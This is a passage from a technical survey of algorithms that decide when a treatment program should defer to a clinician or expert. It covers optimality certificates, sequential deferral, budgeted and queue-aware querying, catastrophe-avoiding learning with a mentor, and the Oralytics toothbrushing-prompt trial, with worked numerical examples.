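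| Program's return | Certificate | Clinician's return | Clinician minus program | Decision under the 0.2 rule | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.50 | −0.53 to −0.05 | clinician | program |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.30 | program | clinician |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.60 | −0.60 to 0.40 | clinician | unclear |

For the patient with the certificate of 0.40, calling the clinician lowers the expected return by at least 0.05. The program may be far from the best policy for this patient, but the clinician is even farther from it. For the patient with the certificate of 0.05, calling her raises the expected return by at least 0.15, which is possible only if she uses treatments or information that the program lacks.

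Dann and colleagues do not give a test for this comparison, but one follows from their return certificate. If the program's return lies between $L$ and $U$, and the clinician's return $\rho^{\text{c}}$ lies between $\underline C$ and $\overline C$, then

$$\underline C - U \;\le\; \rho^{\text{c}} - \rho(\pi) \;\le\; \overline C - L .$$

The clinician should take over if $\underline C - U$ is more than the cost of her time, and the program should continue if $\overline C - L$ is less than that cost. If each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the comparison is right with probability at least 90%. The optimality certificate is enough by itself only when it is small and the clinician has no information or treatments that the program lacks, because her advantage then cannot exceed the certificate.

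For rare patients the test will often be undecided, because the hospital has little data on its clinicians' results with them either.

### Deferring now or at the next visit

When a treatment takes several visits, the hospital also has to decide when the clinician should take over. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, developed a rule for *deferral*, in which the program itself passes a decision to a person. They consider a hospital that receives a treatment policy from elsewhere. Regulators might not let the hospital adapt the policy, and the hospital's patients may differ from those in the original data. But the hospital has records of how its own clinicians treated patients and how those patients fared.

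At each visit, the rule compares letting the clinician make this decision with letting the program make it. Either way, the same deferral rule determines who decides at later visits, so the choice is between deferring now and waiting at least one more visit. The clinician takes over in state $s$ at visit $t$ if

$$P\big(V_t^{\text{program}}(s) < V_t^{\text{clinician}}(s) - \kappa\big) > \tau .$$

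The two values are the expected sums of rewards from this visit on, $\kappa$ is the cost of calling the clinician, and $\tau$ is a threshold. To calculate the probability, the method uses the hospital's records to derive a distribution over possible models of the patients. It estimates each visit separately because the effects of a treatment can change over time. It then draws 200 models, plans backward from the last visit, and counts the models in which the clinician's value is higher by more than $\kappa$.

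Planning ahead matters when harm comes late. In the synthetic test, an episode has 15 steps and eight states, one of which gives a reward of −5 while the others give 1. In three of the harmless states, the program takes actions that make the bad state more likely. Suppose its action leads there 40% of the time and the clinician's action 10% of the time. The immediate reward is 1 either way, so a rule based only on that reward gives no reason to defer to the clinician. But the expected reward at the next step is −1.4 under the program and 0.4 under the clinician.

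The second test uses a diabetes simulator in which a virtual adolescent's response to insulin gradually changes over 24 hours into another patient's. The third and fourth use records of 32,960 people with HIV, whose virus can become resistant to their drugs. In one HIV test, deferral means switching to a second-line therapy from medical guidelines. In the other, it means switching to a therapy that clinical collaborators proposed for a different subtype of the virus.

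Joshi and colleagues compared their rule with a version that considers only immediate rewards and with one that assumes treatment effects never change. They also tested two earlier methods, by Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag, which decide each deferral separately. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of decisions that went to the clinician. The returns exclude the penalty for calling her.

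| | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, second-line therapy | HIV, other subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Clinician alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Sequential deferral | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| Immediate rewards only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Unchanging effects | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
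| Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |

Sequential deferral did better than the clinician alone in all four tests, although the clinician made only a third to a half of the decisions. In the first HIV test, the improvement was only about two standard errors, so the main benefit there was less work for the clinician. Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effects of insulin appear quickly, but a large difference for HIV.

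Using a single model instead of many possible ones lowered the return from 14.79 to 9.31 in the first HIV test and from 8.75 to 6.49 in the second, but hardly changed it in the other two tests. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that their HIV model was much less certain. When the rule defers, their method can also show the clinician how much of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from limited data and how much from chance. In two sample cases, one from the synthetic test and one from the diabetes test, limited data accounted for only about 1% of the variance. For rare cases where it accounts for much more, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the clinician consult several experts or consider experimental treatment.

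These results are good evidence for planning ahead, but they are weak evidence of what real clinicians would achieve. No human made a decision in any of the tests. The diabetes "clinician" was another learned policy that sometimes acted at random, and the HIV "clinicians" were fixed therapies. The HIV returns came from a model fitted to the records, because nobody could observe what would have happened under the new policy. The researchers report each method at its best settings. Sequential deferral did best with thresholds of 0.2 or 0.4, so the clinician took over even when the program was more likely than not to do about as well.

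The rule also has no guarantee comparable to a certificate's. But ORLC-SI could support decisions at each visit too, because it already calculates an upper and a lower value for every state and step. In the earlier two-visit example, the certificate was 0.30 before treatment, and a new certificate at the last visit would be 0.10 for the rest of the treatment.

### Starting with the clinician

A clinician can do better than the best policy based on recorded information. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records do not include frailty. A strong drug helps 80% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones, while a mild drug helps 50% of both. A program that cannot tell the patients apart should give everyone the mild drug, because it helps 50% overall and the strong drug helps 45%. With enough data, the program could certify that the gap between its policy and the best policy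 based on the records is close to zero. A clinician who notices frailty and gives frail patients the mild drug and robust patients the strong one would help 65%.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, propose that the clinician start the treatment and the algorithm take over later. At first, the clinician may notice frailty or early side effects that are missing from the records. Later, the records contain the patient's response to treatment, so the algorithm has more of the information the clinician uses. The best time to switch can differ between patients. The best such policy is at least as good as the clinician alone or the algorithm alone, because never switching and switching immediately are both allowed. However, a hospital that estimates this policy from limited data could still choose a worse one.

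The clinician's intended choice can be useful even when it is wrong. If she gave the strong drug to frail patients because they seemed to need it most, only 30% of all patients would recover. If an algorithm knew her intention and did the opposite, 65% could recover. Laurendeau and colleagues warn that such intentions are hard to collect in a long treatment, since a clinician has little reason to think about a choice that an algorithm will override. Their proposal addresses this by having her make the actual decisions until the switch.

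For a single decision, a hospital can combine a randomized trial with its ordinary records to find out how the strong drug would work for patients to whom the clinician gives the mild one. The trial shows that the strong drug helps 45% of all patients. The records show that it helps 80% of the half who receive it from the clinician. For the other half, the success rate must therefore be

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.5\times 0.80}{0.5} = 0.10 .$$

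Laurendeau and colleagues prove that these two sources are no longer enough to find the best time to switch when there are several visits. They propose a trial that randomly determines, at each visit, whether a patient stays with the clinician or enters the randomized part. With two visits and two treatments, this requires seven groups instead of four.

They tested the approach on synthetic back-pain data, with 630 simulated trial patients and 1,000 simulated ordinary patients. The average score was 9.80 with the clinician alone, 9.88 with the algorithm alone and 10.10 when the clinician started the treatment. In a modified version where unrecorded factors changed the effects of treatment differently, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. The real pain scale ends at 10, so we can infer little about actual patients from the size of these improvements.

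In a 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing that Laurendeau and colleagues describe, physicians also chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group during the first three weeks, until there was enough history for clinicians to trust the program. This group had better control of clotting than the standard-care group, but the trial did not test whether the physicians' early dosing caused the improvement.

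A clinician can also take over only part of a single decision. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes that the program give her a shortlist when it cannot recommend one treatment. The program could, for example, remove every drug whose confidence interval lies entirely below another drug's. But if it cannot observe frailty, it would eventually remove the strong drug, and the clinician could then help only 50% of patients instead of 65%. She therefore needs permission to choose a drug that is not on the list.

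### Do clinicians improve the cases they receive?

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, compared the accuracy of people and a program on the cases the program passed to them. On chest X-rays, when the program passed on about a fifth of cases, the experts' accuracy on those cases was 21 percentage points higher than the program's, so overall accuracy rose by about 4 points. The gain on the cases passed on was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. On a galaxy classification task, people did worse than the program when it passed on more than about 30% of cases, and not reliably better when it passed on fewer.

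This comparison is possible for diagnoses because anyone can check both the expert's answer and the program's once the correct answer is known. For treatments, if the clinician chooses a different drug from the program's, nobody observes what the program's drug would have done. Palomba and colleagues have a second method for when the program's answer is unavailable. It compares cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it, assuming they are otherwise similar.

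A hospital could use the same method with certificates. Suppose clinicians take over when the certificate is above 0.2, and the recovery rate jumps from 60% just below that value to 66% just above it. Clinicians then probably raise the recovery rate by about 6 percentage points for patients near 0.2. The hospital would need about 500 patients on each side of 0.2 for this difference to be statistically significant. It still wouldn't know whether clinicians help patients with a certificate of 1, for whom this matters most.

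How the program announces that it is deferring can also affect the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made diagnoses with help from a model. The model's average accuracy was 10% on 28 of its 135 predictions and 91% on the rest. Some clinicians saw all the predictions, while for others the model could withhold those 28. Withholding them reduced the harm from following wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), summarizing research by Jabbour and colleagues, reports that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

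One possible reason is that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. A message that the program has treated only nine similar patients would be harder to misread. The researchers also used the correct answers to identify the bad predictions in advance, which a real program could not do. A real program would defer in more cases where its advice was right, so clinicians might gain less from its deferrals.

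### What the program learns from a takeover

If clinicians take over every rare case and the program discards the results, its certificates for such patients never shrink. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, describe the opposite problem in a system that pays experts for answers and learns to correct those answers. While the corrections are still poor, a useful expert can seem too expensive. If the system then stops asking that expert, it gets no more data to improve the corrections. A hospital that compares clinicians with a program needs recent data on both, so it may have to divide some borderline cases between them at random. Montreuil and colleagues assume that asking an expert does not change the outcome, just as asking a forecaster does not change the weather. In a takeover, however, the clinician's decision affects the outcome, and the program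 learns only how her treatment worked.

The program can safely use her cases if she chose the treatment from information that its features include. For one treatment, with contexts $x_i$ and rewards $r_i$, the error of the least-squares estimate is

$$\hat\theta-\theta = N^{-1}\Big(\sum_i x_i\eta_i - \lambda\theta\Big), \qquad \eta_i = r_i - x_i^\top\theta .$$

The confidence width is valid if the chance term $\eta_i$ averages zero given the context, the chosen treatment and the earlier cases. The formula does not depend on who chooses the treatment, and the condition still holds if a clinician chooses using only the same context and history, or by tossing a coin. If she also uses a blood test that is in the records but not among the features, the width could be wrong, but the hospital could add the test to the features.

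Optimality certificates can stay large even when the data are valid. If clinicians give 1,000 rare patients drug A and none drug B, the program learns a lot about A and nothing about B. An optimistic program would choose B for the next rare patient because B's upper limit is higher, and the certificate would still be close to 1. The hospital could continue with A, whose return it now knows fairly well, but it would need results from B to find out whether B is better.

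### When the clinician knows more than the records

If the clinician acts on unrecorded information, more data can make the program more confident in a wrong estimate. In the hospital with frail patients, suppose she gives the strong drug to all 1,000 robust patients and the mild drug to all 1,000 frail ones. The program cannot distinguish the two groups, so its only feature is a constant.

| | Strong drug | Mild drug |
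|---|---|---|
| Recoveries among the clinician's patients | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Program's interval | 0.70 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| True success rate if everyone received it | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The interval for the strong drug excludes its true success rate, because the clinician gave the drug only to patients who would respond well. With a regularizer of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this error already appears after about 100 patients. It also makes the comparison between program and clinician wrong. The clinician's return is 0.65, with an ordinary interval from 0.63 to 0.67, while the program's certified return is at least 0.70, so the hospital would put the program in charge. Recovery would then fall from 65% to 45%, and only 10% of frail patients would recover.

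The program would correct itself slowly, because the 1,000 misleading cases would remain in its data. By the width formula, it would give the strong drug to about 2,700 more patients before trying the mild one again. About 540 of them would have recovered under the clinician but not under the program.

The hospital can still use the clinician's cases to estimate her return. Their average result is 65%, and this estimate is correct whatever she noticed, as long as future patients are similar and she keeps making decisions the same way. Only the estimates of how each drug would work for everyone are wrong. The simplest precaution is therefore to use takeover cases to evaluate the clinician but leave them out of the program's estimates, unless she chose using only recorded information.

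The records also put upper and lower bounds on a drug's overall success rate. *Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) studies records from an expert who always makes the best choice but leaves out part of what she saw. In the example, half the patients received the strong drug and 80% of them recovered, so it would help at least 40% of all patients. If the clinician's choices are always best, the strong drug would help at most 50% of the patients who received the mild one. Its overall success rate is therefore between 40% and 65%, a range that includes the true rate of 45%.

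If the clinician sometimes makes mistakes, the hospital can instead assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts affect the relation between treatment and outcome. Steier explains that this gives a range of possible returns for the new policy, and that if the range is wide, the hospital should not trust the evaluation without more data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) uses a similar limit to decide which cases to leave to people, whose help is most valuable when they act on facts the program cannot observe. In *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (2020), Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use records that omit some of these facts to learn faster in a linear contextual bandit.

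None of these methods gives the program data on which patients are frail. The program can use frailty as a feature in later cases if the clinician records it whenever she takes over and someone also records it for the patients she does not see.

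## Asking an expert when help is limited

A hospital may not have enough clinicians for every patient with a large certificate. It then has to decide how often the program may ask for help and which patients should get it. Asking rarely is much riskier when a single error can do permanent harm.

### When one error cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a program that can consult a *mentor*, such as a supervising doctor. In each round, the program observes an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take, and takes that action. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of getting through the round without a *catastrophe*, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs,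 and regret compares the mentor's product with the program's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^{m}(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $x_t$ the input and $y_t$ the program's action. The program never observes the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Suppose three programs each treat 1,000 patients, and a perfect mentor would have a payoff of 1 for every patient.

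| Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 for every patient | 999 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 for two patients, 1 for the rest | 999 | 0.25 |
| 0 for one patient, 1 for the rest | 999 | 0 |

All three programs are equally good when judged by the sum, with a regret of 1, but the third is the worst possible program when judged by the product, because its single disaster is certain and no later success can make up for it.

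Small risks also add up. A program that loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 patients has an ordinary regret of 100, which is $\sqrt T$ and normally considered excellent, but its probability of avoiding a catastrophe is about $10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total loss to approach zero as $T$ grows, not just the average loss, as ordinary regret bounds do.

A program that never observes payoffs needs another way to judge the cases it does not ask about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the mentor chose an action for one input, taking that action for another input lowers the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. With $L=1$, a patient whose test results differ by 0.01 from an earlier patient's can receive the same treatment with at most 1% added risk.

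### Too many places to ask about

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the program almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is safe, and the mentor's choice there gives no information about which action is safe in any other section. The wrong action causes no loss at the edges of a section and the most loss in the middle, where local generalization limits it to $L$ divided by twice the number of sections.

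Suppose there are a million patients, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L=1$. The program asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000 and one in 40,000 on average. Its probability of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-11.25}$, or about one in 77,000.

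The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of patients. If there were a million sections, mistakes would do so little harm that even a program that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With 1,000 sections, a program could ask once in each and have every answer.

### Learning the mentor's policy

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "give the strong drug if the blood value is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, while the policies in the construction have one equal to the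 number of sections. The inputs must also be spread out enough not to pile up on a few exact values. Without this condition, the result requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure.

The algorithm combines two ideas, the first of which is Hedge, a standard method that gives every candidate policy a weight and picks each policy with probability proportional to its weight. At random times the program asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of each policy that would have acted differently. The program can test all the candidates against a single answer, so it soon makes few mistakes.

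The second idea limits the loss from each mistake. Before the program acts, it looks for the nearest earlier case in which it queried the mentor and the mentor chose the action the program is about to take. If that case is farther away than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is a parameter of the algorithm, the program queries the mentor. Otherwise, a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$ to the loss. The number of mistakes grows like $T\varepsilon$, so the total loss is at most that number times $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$.

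The proof also has to show that the program does not ask too often. About $1/\varepsilon$ regions of this size cover the space of inputs, and a question usually makes one of them familiar. It fails to do so if the mentor picks a different action from the one the program proposed, but that happens only when Hedge was wrong. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the rates are

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

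apart from constants and logarithms. Both the regret and the share of cases in which the program asks tend to zero.

With a million patients, these rates give a regret of 0.01 for one feature and 0.52 for ten. The learner asks for help with 10% of patients in the first case and 72% in the second. Reaching a regret of 0.01 with ten features would take $10^{42}$ patients. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible with ever less help, but it is not a practical guide to how many experts a clinic needs.

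The distance rule protects some patients whom a certificate would miss, such as the old patient with kidney disease for whom the linear model's interval was narrow but wrong. The program would ask the expert about her because everyone it had asked about before differed from her in at least one condition.

The guarantee limits only how much worse the program does than the mentor. If her payoff is 0.999 for each patient, meaning a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a program that matches her perfectly over 1,000 patients has no regret but a 63% chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to use AI at all.

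### Thirty alarms and ten appointments

A program with a limit on its total number of questions can still ask about 30 patients on the same day. Suppose a hospital gets 30 certificates above its threshold each day, but its clinicians can take over only ten of the cases. In many of the 30 cases, the program has already chosen well. The cases come from three groups of ten, and past results show how often each group recovers.

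| Group | Certificate | Recovery with program | Recovery with clinician | Gain per case | Extra recoveries from ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Several illnesses | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Drug interactions | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

If the hospital ranks the cases by certificate, the clinicians take the patients with the rare disease and add 0.2 recoveries a day. If it ranks them by expected gain, they take the patients with drug interactions and add 2.5. Even choosing ten patients at random would add 1.2. Ranking by certificate does badly here because the clinicians have hardly more information about the rare disease than the program has.

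Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that ranking by gain is optimal when an expert and a program must each handle a fixed share of the cases. The best rule can also be written as assigning each case to whichever of the two has the higher expected reward after subtracting a penalty for that agent's time. In the example, a penalty between 0.10 and 0.25 for a clinician's time selects the right ten patients. With 20 appointments, the penalty would fall below 0.10.

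A penalty for assigning cases to an agent is useful because patients arrive one at a time, so nobody can rank the whole day's cases in the morning. In the online version by Wu and colleagues, an agent's penalty rises whenever that agent gets more than its share of cases, then gradually falls. This keeps the shares right in the long run but not on any one day. If 15 patients with drug interactions arrive on a Monday, the rule may send more than ten of them to clinicians who have only ten appointments.

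The ranking changes if the hospital wants to avoid even a single catastrophe. Suppose a clinician can raise one patient's payoff from 0.90 to 0.96 or another's from 0.40 to 0.44. The first gain is larger, but helping the first patient gives a product of 0.96 × 0.40 = 0.384, and helping the second gives 0.90 × 0.44 = 0.396. To maximize the product, the hospital should rank patients by the ratio of their payoff with help to their payoff without it, instead of by the difference.

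Certificates are still useful when the hospital does not know the gains. If clinicians have no additional information or treatments, the gain cannot exceed the certificate, so a patient with a certificate of 0.05 can safely wait behind one with a known gain of 0.10. For the rare disease, the hospital has to find out whether its clinicians help. It could split the patients evenly between clinicians and the program for 20 days, which gives 100 results from each. Each clinician appointment used this way adds 0.02 recoveries instead of 0.25, so the test results in about 23 fewer recoveries. The estimated gain would then have a margin of error of about ±0.14, small enough to distinguish 0.02 from 0.25.

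### Learning the gain on a budget

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) treats learning when to ask an expert as a contextual bandit with two actions. For each case, the system either uses a fixed model at no cost or asks an expert at a cost, and the total cost over $T$ cases may not exceed a budget $B$. The expected rewards and the cost are generalized linear functions of the context, with unknown parameters.

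After a short period of random choices, the algorithm defers to the expert if

$$\tilde r_{\text{expert}}(x) - \frac{T}{B}\,\gamma_t\,\tilde c(x) \;>\; \tilde r_{\text{model}}(x).$$

The estimates are optimistic, so $\tilde c$ is the lowest plausible cost. The multiplier $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises when the system uses more than $B/T$ of the budget on a case and falls when it uses less. In the hospital with ten appointments for 30 cases, $T/B$ is 3 and each appointment uses 1 unit of the budget, so a multiplier of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15 per appointment. Once the estimates are accurate, the system selects the patients with drug interactions under that penalty.

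The regret is at most of order $(\mathrm{OPT}/B+1)\,d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and OPT is the total expected reward of the best fixed rule that stays within the budget on average. The guarantee requires a budget larger than $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, ignoring constants. If the hospital uses 20 features and can send a third of its cases to clinicians, it needs at least 32,400 cases to meet this condition, or about three years at 30 a day.

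In simulations with 20 features, 50,000 cases and a budget of 8,000, the average regret per case fell over time, although the budget was about half of what the condition would require with a constant of 1. Reid and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a rule that is given the model's true expected reward and calls the expert whenever that reward is low. This rule did about as well as the algorithm when the expert was good exactly where the model was bad, but worse when the two abilities were unrelated. Ranking by certificate also does not take the expert's ability into account, so it too should work best when experts are strong where the program is weak.

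In these tests, the system learned how well the model would have done even when the expert decided. That assumption is realistic for diagnoses but not for treatments. The theoretical guarantee also covers the harder case, in which the system observes only the result of the chosen option.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) object in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that the generalized linear model is often too restrictive and that the approach is hard to extend to several experts. They instead reduce the number of expert answers needed for training. Training usually requires every expert's answer to every example, even though the correct answers are already known. Their algorithm keeps all the deferral rules that fit the data so far. For each example, it picks one expert at random and asks that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about them.

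This method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. Part of the reduction is automatic, because asking at most one of three experts already cuts the queries to a third. The method reduces the work before deployment, but it does not limit how many cases the finished rule sends to people.

### Experts who come and go

Clinicians work in shifts, and their accuracy can change as they get tired or gain experience. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the list of available experts to differ from case to case. The program classifies each case itself or defers to an expert on the list. The only feedback is whether the chosen answer was right. The program is not shown the correct class when it picks the wrong one, or what the other experts would have answered.

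The algorithm keeps a linear score for each class and each expert and usually takes the available option with the highest score. In round $t$, it instead picks an available option at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$, or one half in the first few rounds. After observing the result, it adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It gives more weight to results from options it was unlikely to choose, to make up for the rounds in which it did not try them. Before each adjustment, it centers the scores of the available options, so an absent expert's score does not change until she returns.

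The expected regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, assuming one linear rule can achieve as low a training loss as making the best choice separately for each case. Random choices alone account for about 15,000 of every million cases. With four classes and three experts who are always available, about 6,400 of those choices would send the case to an expert. A hospital would have to reserve appointments for these cases, even though the program picks them without regard to the patient's needs.

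Dang and colleagues improve the rate to $\sqrt T$ under an additional condition, but the condition practically rules out useful experts, so only the slower rate applies when experts are worth asking. It requires one option to have at least $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total score, where a class's score is its probability of being correct and an expert's score is 1 minus her expected cost. The class scores add up to 1, so an expert can never have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if one class is nearly certain and the experts score almost nothing. With a million cases, every expert would need an expected cost of at least about 0.999, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1.

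The main test used three simulated experts and 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each expert always recognized two of the categories and guessed on the others. During the run, the experts' availability changed and their specialties gradually shifted. The first expert, for example, went from categories 1 and 2 to categories 3 and 4. The program kept choosing experts who were mostly right on the articles it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose throughout the change. It used a different step size from the one in the theorem and an exploration rate that fell faster, which meant about 6,100 random choices. In another test, which used real people's labels for small images, the program had lower costs and higher accuracy than a rule based on the model's confidence.

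### Buying an answer without following it

An expert who is often wrong can still be worth asking if her errors are predictable. Suppose a program's own temperature forecast has an average squared error of 3. A weather station charges 0.5 per reading, and its readings are 2 degrees too high on average, with random noise of variance 0.25. If the program uses the readings unchanged, its average loss, counting both squared error and the fee, is 4.25 + 0.5 = 4.75, so it should rely on its own forecast. If it first subtracts 2 degrees, the loss falls to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and it should always buy the reading.

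Montreuil and colleagues' system learns to correct experts' answers. It chooses an expert and a correction before it sees the answer. If the program's own forecast is $h$ and the expert answers $M$, the final prediction is $M + \Delta(M-h)$. The correction $\Delta$ is a polynomial, cubic in the experiments, so it can remove a constant bias and discount answers far from the program's forecast. The system fits one correction for each expert and one for all of them together, then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. A new expert can benefit from the shared correction before she has much of a record.

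To decide whether to buy an answer, the system estimates the expert's error under the best possible correction. Errors from when the correction was still poor make this estimate too high, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total overstatement grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. The algorithm limits the influence of the results that could distort its estimates the most, and buys an answer if its optimistic estimate of the saving is larger than the fee. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T\log T$ relative to an ideal system that knows all the probabilities but must also fix its correction in advance. The theorem assumes that the best corrections and their errors are linear in known features.

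In tests on synthetic data and weather records from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi, the system had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged, beating the best of them by 2% to 7%. The experts were simulated sensors and prediction models. On the Jena data, raising the fee to fifty times its original level reduced the share of cases in which the system bought an answer from 96% to 0.1% and almost eliminated its advantage. A hospital could use the same method with a clinician's prognosis, but not with a clinician's choice of treatment.

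### When cases have to wait

If a threshold sends 30 cases a day to staff who can handle ten, 100 cases are waiting after five days. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a program that considers this queue when deciding whether to ask an expert. For each question, the program receives a language model's answer with a confidence signal. It either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right but may be busy. It learns whether the model was right only after an expert reviews the question.

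The optimal rule sends a question to the experts if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of one more review. The cost of a review includes the extra waiting it causes for later questions, so it rises with queue length. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. These numbers give the following cutoffs in the last round.

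| Questions already waiting | Send to an expert if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

The program has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it gets no data on the answers it accepts. If the model happens to be right in a few reviews, the program could stop asking the expert too early. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses the lowest plausible accuracy for each level, so it asks more often while it has little data. In the two-action problem of Reid and colleagues, the system can use optimistic estimates for both options because it also observes the result when it uses the model.

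With $K$ confidence levels, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the cutoffs, regret grows only like $K\log T$.

The experiments measured confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, this measure was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A program that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the learning algorithm. On mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, the program was competitive with the standard version of the algorithm.

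These cutoffs assume that experts are always right, so they are too high for a real hospital. If experts were right only 80% of the time, sending a question to an idle expert in the last round would be worthwhile only when the model's accuracy was below 49%, instead of 69%. The program would also learn from reviews that were sometimes wrong, so it would need to correct its estimates of the model's accuracy for the experts' errors.

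## Digital health trials that watch a learning system

Researchers have often tested contextual bandits in phone apps that decide when to send participants a health message. An unwanted message does little harm, so staff can leave each decision to the program, whereas a clinician might take over during a treatment. Staff watch the system for faults, and when the program fails, a simple rule replaces its decision.

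### A program that sends toothbrushing prompts

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. Participants get an electric toothbrush that records when and how long they brush, and twice a day a program decides whether to send them a prompt, such as a question about brushing or a chance to win a gift. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each patient took part for 70 days, so the program made 140 decisions per patient.

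The context has four parts: whether it is morning or evening, how long the participant brushed over the past week, how many prompts she received in that time, and whether she opened the app the day before. The reward is the number of seconds she brushes well, up to 180, minus a penalty if she has recently had many prompts. People start to ignore prompts that come too often, and the penalty lets a bandit take some account of this later effect.

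The program uses *Thompson sampling*, which explores by choosing at random and favors the action that is more likely to be better. It assumes that the benefit of a prompt in context $s$ is linear, $f(s)^\top\beta$, and keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of $\beta$. The probability of sending a prompt is

$$\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[g\big(f(s)^\top\beta\big)\big],$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. However sure the program is, a participant therefore has at least a 20% and at most an 80% chance of a prompt. Every Sunday the program updates the distribution using the data from all participants so far.

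After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked whether the program had learned when prompts help or whether its estimates had just changed by chance. For each of 16 contexts, they simulated the trial 500 times with a prompt that had no effect in that context, and compared the resulting estimates with those from the real trial. They highlight three of these contexts.

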